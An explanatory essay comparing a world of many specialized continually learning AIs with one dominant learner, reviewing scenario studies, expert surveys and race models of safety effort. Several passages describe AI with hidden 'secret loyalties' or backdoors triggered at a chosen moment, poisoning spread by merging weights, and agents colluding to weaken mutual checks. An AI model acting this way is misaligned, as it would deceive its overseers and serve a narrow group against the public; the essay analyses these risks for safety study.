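# Many Specialized Learning AIs or One Dominant Learner: The Safety Consequences

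## Specialized learners, a dominant learner and the four risks compared

Continual learning is an AI system's lasting improvement from experience after its release, mainly through changes to its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its behavior. Most commercial language models so far have not had it. Developers train, test and release a model, then leave its weights unchanged until the next version. Some researchers expect that to change soon, and they disagree about what the industry would look like afterwards. Competing firms might own specialized learners, each of which has built up skill in one domain, such as litigation or chip design. Alternatively, one firm might own a dominant learner, a single continually learning system that does most jobs in the economy.

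A dominant learner gives one company a great deal of power, and one bad update could reach every customer at once. Specialized learners spread that power out, but someone has to check each one, and their owners may skimp on safety to keep up with rivals. Several of these first impressions weaken once we specify what is being counted as one or many.

### Changing the weights and keeping notes

A toy model has a single weight, *w*, and answers any input *x* with *w* times *x*. Its developer has set *w* to 2, but in a new job the right answer is always three times the input. Given the input 3, the model answers 6, and a supervisor corrects this to 9. A standard training rule changes the weight by a small learning rate times the error times the input. With a rate of 0.1, that is 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9, so *w* becomes 2.9. Given the input 4, the model now answers 11.6, close to the correct 12, although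 nobody showed it that case. A system that only keeps notes would store "input 3, answer 9" and leave *w* at 2, so it would get the old case right but answer 8 to the new one.

Real assistants keep far richer notes than this. According to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's model Claude appears to remember its users because it stores chat information in a separate database and consults it when needed. Retrieval works similarly, with software looking up documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Developers have also lengthened the context window, the text a model can take in at once, to as much as two million word-pieces, or roughly 25 novels. All of these methods give the model more information without changing its weights.

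People disagree about whether notes are enough for a whole job. In the toy case, a better note ("multiply by three") would close the gap entirely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has argued harder than most for continual learning, doubts that this works for many skills. In his example, a series of students who have never played the saxophone each try once and write notes for the next. He argues that no quantity of notes would let the last student play well on a first attempt. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI taking the opposite view, that continued scaling of existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method.

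Changing a model's weights can make it worse at earlier tasks, a problem that notes avoid. When the toy model returns to its old job, where doubling was correct, it answers 11.6 to an input of 4 instead of 8. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and in large models it can also weaken safety training. Developers reduce it by mixing old material in with the new. Another common method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It works better for small adjustments than for entirely new tasks.

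A weight fork is a copy of a model whose weights have diverged from the original's through its own experience. Pooling means merging what separate copies have learned back into one model. Suppose one copy of the toy model works where the answer is three times the input, and ends with a weight of 3, while another works where the answer equals the input, and ends with a weight of 1. Averaging them gives 2, the weight both started from, so the merged model loses what each copy learned. A real model has billions of weights and can hold many lessons at once, so pooling does not have to fail this way. But pooling is harder than updating one copy, and a firm could learn to update single copies years before it learns to pool them.

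### Sutskever's specialists and Patel's pooled learner

Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever discussed both industry structures in an interview that Patel published on November 25, 2025. Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). The company had released no model, product or paper by autumn 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) had reported that a launch was days away, but none followed.

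Sutskever compared superintelligence to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that already knows every job. Patel inferred that if copies of one model learn every trade at the same time and their owner merges the results, the merged model becomes functionally superintelligent even if it never improves its own learning algorithm. No human organization has been able to combine its members' learning this way, because humans cannot merge their minds.

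Later in the conversation, Patel asked why the gains would not all go to whichever company got such a learner working first. Sutskever answered that in the recent history of AI, when one company makes an advance, the others scramble to produce something similar and prices fall. He expected this to happen again, and he expected competition to lead companies to specialize. One company's AI would be much better at some complicated area of economic activity, another's at a different area, and a third's at litigation. Patel objected that a human-like learner could simply learn the other specialties too. Sutskever agreed that it could, but said that by then each leader would have put a huge amount of computing and experience into its own field, and a rival would decide not to repeat that effort.

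Patel objected that the niches would form this way only if many firms started at about the same time, each down a different branch. He argued that the first firm to build such a learner could put an instance into every job in the economy. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said his strong intuition was that things would not go that way.

The objection is stronger than Sutskever's brief reply suggests. The effort of repeating someone else's learning explains why a newcomer would avoid an occupied niche, but not why different firms would occupy the niches in the first place. If one company has a year's head start and uses it to enter every trade, the same effort would deter its rivals everywhere. The case for specialists would hold if rivals arrived within months of the leader, in fields that take years to master. Sutskever expects several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the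 same time, so his position is consistent, but in the interview he supported it with little beyond the track record and his intuition. He also leads a company that would have to catch up with larger ones, which gives him a stake in the answer.

In the same passage, Sutskever also suggested that developers could make a superintelligent AI narrow on purpose. This differs from specialization through investment, in which a litigation system might be able to learn virology but stays narrow only until its owner decides to teach it. A system that cannot learn virology offers a more dependable kind of safety, but Sutskever did not explain how to build one.

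Patel's view had shifted a week after the interview, when Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that the first firm to achieve continual learning would not gain a runaway lead. He expected continual learning to arrive in stages, as other abilities of language models have. One lab would make some initial progress, and competitors would work out roughly how the feature works from its product, then copy and improve it. He also expected diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a great deal on the job, the next thousand learning less, and the millionth unlikely to meet something important that all the others missed. He added that earlier advantages that people had expected to compound, such as data from chat users, had done little to reduce competition.

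Patel guessed that the gains might follow a power law in the number of deployed copies, but he gave no exponent, and the exponent determines how much this helps the leader. If the error rate in a job is proportional to *n*^(−*a*), where *n* is the number of copies at work, a leader with ten times as many copies as its rival would make about 21% fewer errors if *a* is 0.1, and about 68% fewer if *a* is 0.5. Customers might accept the smaller gap for a lower price, but probably not the larger one.

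By August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he expected the benefits of leading to accelerate. The best model attracts more users with harder work, their feedback improves it, and the improvement attracts more users. He also expected switching suppliers to become harder. Customers lose little by switching today, but replacing an AI that has spent months learning their business would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one from scratch. He also predicted that AI minds would become more varied. By his count, fewer than five prominent ones exist, and they resemble each other because they learned from roughly the same data. Different experience would make them less alike.

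These predictions do not all favor one firm. Switching costs keep customers with their current supplier, so they could preserve four suppliers as easily as one. Returns can diminish within each job and still accelerate overall if the leader keeps entering new jobs. The August essay makes a dominant learner look more plausible than the December one did, but it also allows for a few entrenched general-purpose rivals, an outcome neither man had described in the interview.

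### Firms, models and domains

The phrase "one or many" conflates three numbers that can vary separately: how many firms there are, how many distinct models they operate, and how many domains each model covers.

| Arrangement | Firms | Distinct models | Domains per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's niches | Many | Many | One or a few |
| Patel's pooled learner | One | One | Nearly all |
| One firm with a weight fork for each customer | One | Thousands | One or a few |
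| Specialists built on a shared base model | Many | Many, closely related | One or a few |
| Entrenched general rivals | A handful | A handful | Nearly all |

A single firm could plausibly run thousands of models. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with low-rank adaptation, as Transformer reported, and each of those customers runs a slightly different system on the same frozen base. Full weight forks would differ more and cost more to run, because a server is efficient only when it handles many requests against the same weights at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel put the efficient number above 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek V3, and estimated that serving an individual from a private fork could take a hundred times as much computing. Large companies would therefore get their own forks, while most individuals would share a model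 with other users.

Many firms can also build on one base model, the general model from which developers train specialized or customer versions. Cognition, a company that sells AI programmers, trained its coding model SWE-2.1 on top of an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to a November 2026 item in AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. The two companies' models may share flaws, depending on how much of the Moonshot model survives in Cognition's. Even developers who start from scratch may end up with similar models. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that pre-trained models are all much the same because they learn from the same data, and that differences begin to appear only in later training.

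A single system may combine both arrangements. Patel credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the idea of specialized agents that do their jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model. The owner would then have a dominant learner, even though each customer would deal with a specialist.

The number of firms in the economy can also be a poor measure of competition. If each niche has one occupant, as in Sutskever's picture, a law firm that wants a litigation AI has only one serious supplier, however many AI companies exist. That supplier faces little pressure from rivals until a company in a neighboring niche decides to enter.

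### The four risks

Oversight capacity is the amount of competent testing, monitoring and correction that developers, customers and governments can supply. The risk is that the systems need more oversight than is available. Continual learning raises the need under either structure, since a test result describes the weights only as they were on the day of the test. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel proposes inspecting developers monthly or quarterly instead of checking each model once before release. Monthly inspection would mean 12 examinations a year for one pooled model and 24,000 for 2,000 weight forks, unless inspectors can examine just a sample of the forks. But each of the 12 would have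 to cover litigation, chip design and everything else the pooled model does, and an inspector would have to consider whether something the model learned in one trade has changed how it behaves in another.

Power concentration means that a few people or organizations gain control that others can no longer check. A dominant learner is the obvious route, because its owner would supply most of the economy's skilled work and could withhold it. Specialized learners could also lead to it, since some niches matter far more than others and a government might command several firms at once. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever worried more about the power of the AI itself. He said it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he was not sure how.

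A developer also has to decide how much time, money and speed to give up to make its system safer. Competitive pressure is dangerous when fear of being overtaken by a rival makes a developer give up less than it otherwise would. Sutskever described the market as a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, and gave escaping it as a reason to do research without selling products. Continual learning could increase this pressure. Patel's example is Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company used internally from February 2026 and released in June. If models learn mainly from use, delaying release for four months out of caution means losing four months of learning. A dominant firm with a secure lead could wait, but it could also neglect safety, because its customers would have nowhere else to go.

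Correlated failure occurs when several systems or users fail together more often than they would by chance. Imagine ten systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. If they fail only together, from a common cause such as a flaw in their shared base model, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases, but a hospital's backup system protects it only if the failures are independent. Pooling what the copies learn can also cause correlated failure. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* raises the unsolved problem that a malicious user might plant a hidden behavior in one copy and have the merging process spread it to everyone.

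No economy yet contains either structure, so all the evidence on these risks is indirect. Scenario studies and expert surveys record what informed people think would happen. They can reveal a missing step in an argument, but not how often events would follow that course. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how much speed a careful developer loses, and changing an assumption can reverse the result. Experiments can isolate a cause, but with small stakes and over hours or weeks. Deployed AI systems provide evidence of outages, market shares and what developers did under pressure, though mostly from models whose weights stayed fixed between releases. Banking, nuclear power and aviation offer decades of accidents and near misses under stronger and weaker competition, but reactors and airliners do not change their own designs while in service.

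## Scenario studies and expert surveys on who would hold power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, strong enough to block any challenge. A world government could be one, and so could an AI that had disarmed every rival. In a multipolar world, several AIs, companies or states hold roughly comparable power. A dominant learner falls somewhere between the two, since courts, armies and foreign governments would still exist unless its owner subdued them. Arguments about singletons therefore apply to a dominant learner only to the extent that market success can lead to that kind of control.

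### One ruler or a balance of power

The case for one system starts with the race between developers. Two developers who each fear losing may both release too early, although each would rather wait if the other did, and this also happens in some formal models of competition. A single body has no rival to fear, so it can stop for a year to fix a fault. It can also prevent anyone else from building something dangerous, which one developer among many cannot do.

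Both steps have gaps. A firm that dominates the American economy may still be racing a Chinese developer, so the argument holds only if one actor dominates the whole world. And having the power to impose restraint doesn't give that actor a motive to use it. An owner who wrongly believes its system is safe sees no reason to wait, and in a true singleton nobody else can make it wait, so the outcome depends on one developer's judgment.

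Another argument for fewer projects compares building an AI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds a few catastrophic balls. If each project has a 2% chance of producing a catastrophic system, and the projects fail independently, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The argument assumes that one bad system is enough for a catastrophe, which would be true if attack is much easier than defense, as it may be with engineered diseases. Where defense is easier, nine sound systems might contain the tenth. Continual learning makes the draws harder to count, because a system that changes its weights every day counts as more than one draw, as does a firm with 2,000 weight forks.

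The first argument for having many systems is that developers can learn from mistakes. If the first powerful AI has bad goals but cannot take over, they can study what went wrong and build the next one differently, whereas with a single dominant AI they get only one attempt. This helps only with flaws found early, since a flaw that stays hidden for years could be in every system by the time anyone finds it.

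Many systems could also hold each other back, but this depends heavily on how fast capability doubles. Suppose one developer is ahead of four equal rivals, and everyone's capability doubles at the same steady rate. With a head start of *L* months and a doubling time of *D* months, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as each rival. If the lead is six months and the doubling time is a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as each rival, and the four rivals combined are almost three times as capable as the leader. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable as each rival and 16 times as capable as all four combined. Adding up capabilities like this is crude. Long training runs and the time it takes to build data centers slow the doubling. Continual learning could remove the first of these delays, because a system that learns on the job might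 not have to wait for its next training run.

The rivals also have to notice the danger and act together, and the usual multipolar argument overlooks that this is harder when the learners are specialized. Companies that build the same kind of product can recognize each other's faults, but the owner of a litigation system may not know whether a competitor's chip-design system has hidden a flaw in a circuit. Although Sutskever's niches would spread ownership widely, each system might have fewer competent critics than it would among a handful of general-purpose rivals.

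Good computer security would stop a trustworthy AI from disabling a dangerous one, just as it stops a dangerous AI from sabotaging its rivals. Measures that make a takeover harder therefore tend to preserve a multipolar world, whether or not that world is safer.

### A single Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined a concrete version of the choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do any task humans routinely do. They compare how racing, information security and power would differ if the US government centralized AGI development, either by merging the existing Western projects or by shutting down all but the leading one.

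Merging would remove most racing among Western companies, but regulation could also reduce it, and some competition is useful. Rivals have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to pause at the critical moment. However, China might centralize in response or try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A larger bureaucracy could also slow it down. Politicians who had sold the project to the public as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop halfway.

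The main information security concern is theft of a model's weights. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, which could attract more serious attacks sooner. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether the added difficulty of theft would outweigh the stronger motive. Their best guess is that centralizing would protect weights better against small groups than against China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

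The effect on power is the clearest of the three. Centralizing development in one project removes the outsiders who have the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The project no longer has to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else gets weaker ones. It would also work closely with the US government, and two centers of power would start to act as one. A charter could forbid political lobbying or require the project to license its models to many companies. But the government could repeal such rules, whereas a company that faces competitors has to offer good access to its models to survive.

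They conclude, with heavy hedging, that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. Their conclusion about centralizing rests partly on their own estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is below 10%. They had not modeled how this risk trades off against the others.

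One online reader of the note commented that its reasoning made sense but depended entirely on a low estimate of the risk of an AI takeover. Too much power in human hands is a problem only if humans still control the AI, so someone who thinks a takeover is likely should give more weight to slowing down and less to keeping owners separate. This is the strongest of the replies because it could reverse the note's conclusion even if the reasoning is sound.

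Another reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the least secure one. This objection is strongest when all the projects have equally capable models, since stealing from a less advanced project yields only a less capable model.

Readers also disagreed about the speed of progress. One argued that centralizing would slow it enormously and that the note had missed this effect, the most important one. The reader cited nuclear fusion, where many groups learned quickly in the 1960s until funding narrowed to one approach. Another answered that fusion had needed better magnets and materials, and that this difficulty had led to centralization. A further reply was that most of the dangers depend on how capable the AI is, so a fair comparison should hold capability fixed and let the date vary. If a merged project reaches a given capability two years sooner, governments have two years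 less to prepare. If merging slows the work, they have longer, which favors merging.

Forethought's 2024 note also includes a compromise in which a central project would only train and safety-test base models. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would produce specialized models built on a shared base. The companies would still compete to some extent, but the central project could cut off any company that displeased it, and a flaw in the base model would affect every model built on it.

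### When the single actor is a company

A dominant learner's owner would be a company that had won its position in a market, without a government merging or closing its rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, considers which kind of developer could turn a lead in AI into de facto rule over the world. The scenario requires an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader outgrows everyone else before they can react. The note rates a company as less likely to get that far than a government or a coalition of governments, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor its work, and can take it over once the danger becomes plain.

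If a company did get that far, the result could be worse, because corporate governance was not designed for political power. By default, the chief executive or the company's governing bodies would control its AI, and a chief executive with such a system might outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to the largest shareholders, who are a small fraction of society.

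The threat of a government takeover offers limited reassurance. It works only if officials notice in time and do not yet depend on the company so heavily that they cannot act. Even then, it produces a hastily assembled state project, which is close to the arrangement that the 2024 note judged probably harmful.

One worry about a state project is weaker when the single actor is a firm, because a dominant learner improves by working, which gives its owner a strong reason to sell its services widely. But the owner could rent out a capable system, pool what every copy learns, and keep the improved model for its own use. Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before release, which created a short-lived gap of this kind between what it and its customers could use.

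A company that wins the AGI market can also lose it. According to Forethought's 2024 note, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, a second developer could take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Antitrust law also favors competition. The calculation is less reassuring for AIs that improve through use, because a newcomer that buys enough chips would still lack the experience the leader's system has gained over years of use.

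The same note contains a proposal to limit a leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Continual learning would make that rule harder to write, because much of the leader's advantage might come from experience after release, which a limit on training computation alone would miss. Regulators could instead require the sale of weights from, say, a year earlier, including what the model had learned from experience by then. But those weights might also contain information about customers' businesses.

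### From market dominance to a seizure of power

Anyone who seizes a state needs other people's cooperation. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to process the orders, and engineers have to keep the power on. Coups often fail when enough of these people refuse. In a 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden examined how AI could remove this obstacle. The route has three parts: a workforce whose consent the plotters do not need, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

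A dominant learner could supply all of them. As it takes over jobs in logistics, communications and security, it replaces people who might have refused an illegal order. Whether it would refuse depends on how its owner trained it. Buyers would presumably demand a system that obeys the law, so a plotter inside the company would want one that behaves perfectly until a particular moment. Forethought calls such undetected biases toward a developer or a small group "secret loyalties". The system could give advice that slightly favors the group, or it could contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior. Exclusive access would make outsiders, who have weaker systems, less able to find the hidden loyalty or resist its effects.

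Pooling makes the second part easier. A plotter who corrupts the merged model reaches every customer with the next update, and each update is another chance to corrupt the model after it has passed inspection. With separately trained specialists, the plotter would have to corrupt several companies' systems or persuade their owners to join in, because a hidden loyalty in a litigation system, for example, gives nobody control of an army's drones.

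Even so, having many specialized AIs protects a country less than it might seem. If one company supplies the AI for both the armed forces and the police, forty others that supply AI for accounting and chip design add little protection. A loyalty planted in a shared base model might also survive in the specialists that developers build from it. And fierce competition can help a plotter, because it gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would have found the planted loyalty.

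The least certain step in the scenario is from commercial dominance to armed force, because a firm can do most of a country's office work without controlling its weapons. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, keep people in the chain of command, and have outside experts check the AI for hidden loyalties before each update. The scenario is useful mainly because it shows where such defenses belong. It cannot be used to estimate the probability of a coup, since nobody has attempted one this way.

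### Losing control without a coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could also lose control without anyone taking it from them, which they called "gradual disempowerment". According to the summary in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), power is spread as widely as it is today because economies, states and cultures need human labor, thought and consent. As AI replaces each of these, the ordinary checks on power, such as strikes, consumer choice and votes, may weaken.

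If AI did nearly all of a country's paid work, citizens could lose power without anyone acting maliciously or breaking the law. A general strike would cost employers almost nothing. The government would collect most of its revenue from a few AI companies and their owners, which would give them more influence over it. Citizens might keep the vote, but their representatives would rely on AI advisers to draft and explain the laws.

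Having many owners does not prevent AI from replacing human workers and could speed up the process. Each firm replaces its staff because its rivals are doing so, and a firm that holds back loses business without changing the outcome. Continual learning adds a second pressure, because owners keep the versions of a system that win the most work. Behavior that reduces sales, such as turning down profitable but harmful jobs, therefore tends to disappear even if nobody intends to remove it. A dominant owner could in principle resist both pressures, but it would also profit from giving in to them.

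One objection is that political influence does not depend so directly on work. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and politicians court them. One reply is that retired people live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no society has yet existed that needs almost nobody's work. Another objection is that a slow decline gives voters time to respond, for example by taxing AI companies or giving every citizen a share in them. The scenario leaves open whether they would respond in time. It is also of little use for comparing the two structures, because the same decline could happen under one owner. But it does show that dividing AI among many companies would not necessarily keep people in charge of it.

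### Specialists that add up to a general system

The researcher Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated AI services, each with a bounded task, than from a single agent. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. It is appealing for safety because a service that translates a contract and then stops has less opportunity to pursue its own plans than an agent that runs a company for years. Specialized learners fit the model only partly, since a system that carries experience from one job to the next has a less clearly bounded task.

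Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, ask what happens if nobody keeps the services apart. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it individually. They give the example of four agents producing a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent takes the request and divides it up, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyze the trends. The first then assembles the report.

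The group at Google DeepMind expects economics to favor a network of specialized agents, because a customer with a simple task will not pay for the most expensive general model. Common communication standards let agents from different companies find and hire one another. The network could become general slowly, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone introduces software that is much better at dividing up work. Agents might also hire people for the work they cannot do. When the paper appeared, most models could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Models now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more, so customers have less need to combine several agents for a hard job, though the argument about cost still holds.

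A patchwork would be hard to notice. A developer can test a single model before release, but a network can form without anyone releasing it, and there may be no clear moment when it arrives. Each owner of a specialized learner could truthfully report a narrow system even though the combined system had broad abilities. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for clusters that trade with each other constantly.

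They still think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI. An overseer cannot easily read one model's internal reasoning, but can see and regulate transactions between agents. In their proposed market, every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, keeps records that nobody can alter, and puts down a deposit that it loses if it behaves harmfully. Automatic circuit breakers slow or halt trading when activity looks dangerous.

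Much of this depends on conditions that competition tends to weaken. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose work to careless ones. The proposal tries to address this by letting certified agents charge more. Human approval of important actions stops working when there are millions of them. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high together without communicating, and agents might coordinate on worse things in the same way. Agents copied from one base model may cooperate more smoothly, which helps the network get work done but makes them worse at checking each other. Whoever runs the market would also have a lot of power, including the power to exclude a company's agents.

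That last problem also arises in *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), which favors specialists more openly. In its design, "judge" models rate thousands of existing models on qualities such as accuracy or legality, and a "router" sends each request to the most suitable one. The paper argues that a narrow model is easier to test and repair, because its inputs are more limited and experts can agree on the right answers. A small developer could then compete by excelling at one thing. Six of the ten authors work at Martian, which has a commercial interest in routing, so the paper probably presents routing favorably.

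The paper's objections include the possibility that a few companies could come to control the specialists or the routing. Control of the routing deserves more attention than the paper gives it. A router determines which specialists earn money, and it receives every request and information about how well each model handled it. If the router keeps learning, its owner could end up with something close to a dominant learner, built from other companies' work.

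### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, affordable efforts to reduce the risk.

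| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Multi-agent risks | 109 | Below the top five | More than 5% | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the estimated chance of catastrophe is nearly the same for power centralization and competition, with 95% confidence intervals of about 12% to 25% and 12% to 22%. The estimates differ more with mitigations, which lower the figure by roughly 10 percentage points for competition and 7 for power centralization. This could mean that experts find a race easier to control than a monopoly, which would favor many regulated firms over one. The comparison is limited, however, because different people rated the two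 risks, each imagined their own mitigations, and the study did not ask which measures would work.

In written comments, one expert feared that established companies would use their control of computing and distribution to force out new laboratories, possibly including Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. One participant saw multi-agent risks, which cover conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems, more as a catalyst for other dangers than as a separate danger. Another worried less about the first AGI suddenly taking off than about many systems coordinating faster than people could intervene. A third expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could switch them off to find a fault.

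The percentages are probably too high as forecasts. Experts in a field tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through other participants, and 163 completed the survey. The experts also disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale, and repeated rounds can clear up misunderstandings but can't make up for having few past cases to learn from.

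The survey's definitions make it hard to apply its results to the choice between specialized learners and a dominant one. "Power centralization" included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a rating of catastrophe could refer to economic loss rather than dictatorship. "Competitive dynamics" covered races between states as well as between companies. The experts did not give separate ratings for a world where one firm's system did most jobs and a world where forty firms each held a niche. An expert who gave power centralization an 18% chance of catastrophe might have been thinking of one AI company, five of them, or a government that uses AI to watch its citizens.

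## Mathematical models of competition and safety effort

Unlike the Delphi experts' ratings, mathematical models can show, if one accepts their assumptions, how the danger from competition changes with the number of rivals and with how much each rival stands to gain. Most of these models describe a race to build one very powerful general AI, so they fit the contest to become the dominant learner better than the years after someone has won it.

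### A race that carelessness can win

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so more safety means slower progress, and the team with the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

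A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ. If it goes just below, it wins and expects a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is above 1.

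If the teams' skills are 0.8 and 0.6, the lead is 0.2. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%. The danger comes from the team close behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in race games choose the unsafe option more often when they are losing.

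When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the skills of *n* teams divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length. The average lead is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), and the average risk of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 2/3 for two teams, 5/6 for five and 10/11 for ten.

The teams are safer when none of them knows any team's skill, including its own, because no team can see that a rival is close behind and reduce its safety effort in response. The risk is then 1/2 for two teams, 4/5 for five and 9/10 for ten.

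Adding rivals can also reduce the danger in this model. Armstrong and colleagues consider a case in which each team knows only its own skill. When skill matters much more than cutting corners, only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *µ* at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, their formula gives a disaster risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

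### A developer with no rivals

A lone developer in this model has no reason to hurry, so it chooses full safety (*s* = 1) and the risk is zero. (The formula *n*/(*n* + 1), which would give one half, applies only to two or more teams.) The model favors a dominant learner because it assumes that all the danger comes from haste and that anyone who takes enough time can make the system perfectly safe. In practice, a company that misses a hidden flaw would set *s* to 1 in good faith and still cause the disaster.

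The model also treats a disaster as the loss of everything the developer cares about, so a lone developer has the same interest in safety as everyone else. Real companies often bear only part of the damage because many AI harms fall on third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed, diffuse or hard to trace.

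To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose a disaster causes a total loss of 1, of which the firm bears a share *b*, and a safety level of *s* costs the firm *s*²/2, so that each further improvement costs more than the last. The firm then minimizes *b*(1 − *s*) + *s*²/2, which gives *s* = *b*. If it bears the whole loss, it chooses full safety, as before. If it bears 30%, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. That is slightly worse than in the two-team race, even though the firm has no rival. The cost curve is invented, so the 70% is only an illustration, but a firm that ignores most of the damage will spend too little on safety under any curve of this general shape.

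*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. The hazard of a disaster that ends all profits rises as the frontier advances. A monopolist also takes risks in this model, continuing until the proportional gain in profit from another step equals the hazard. If another month of development would raise all later profits by 2%, the monopolist goes ahead unless that month's chance of disaster is above 2%. If the disaster would cost the public nine times what it costs the firm, and the public gains nothing from the extra month, the right limit counting both losses would be 0.2%.

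Firms in this model still show some restraint when they have a rival. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop no earlier than a monopolist would, and no later than the point where continuing would not be worthwhile even against a rival that did not advance. In several of the cases the two economists worked out, these limits are close together. But if a firm learns too late that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

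### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In the 2013 model, a new team brings its own skill and takes nothing from the others. In practice, developers compete for the same chips and researchers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this scarcity. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

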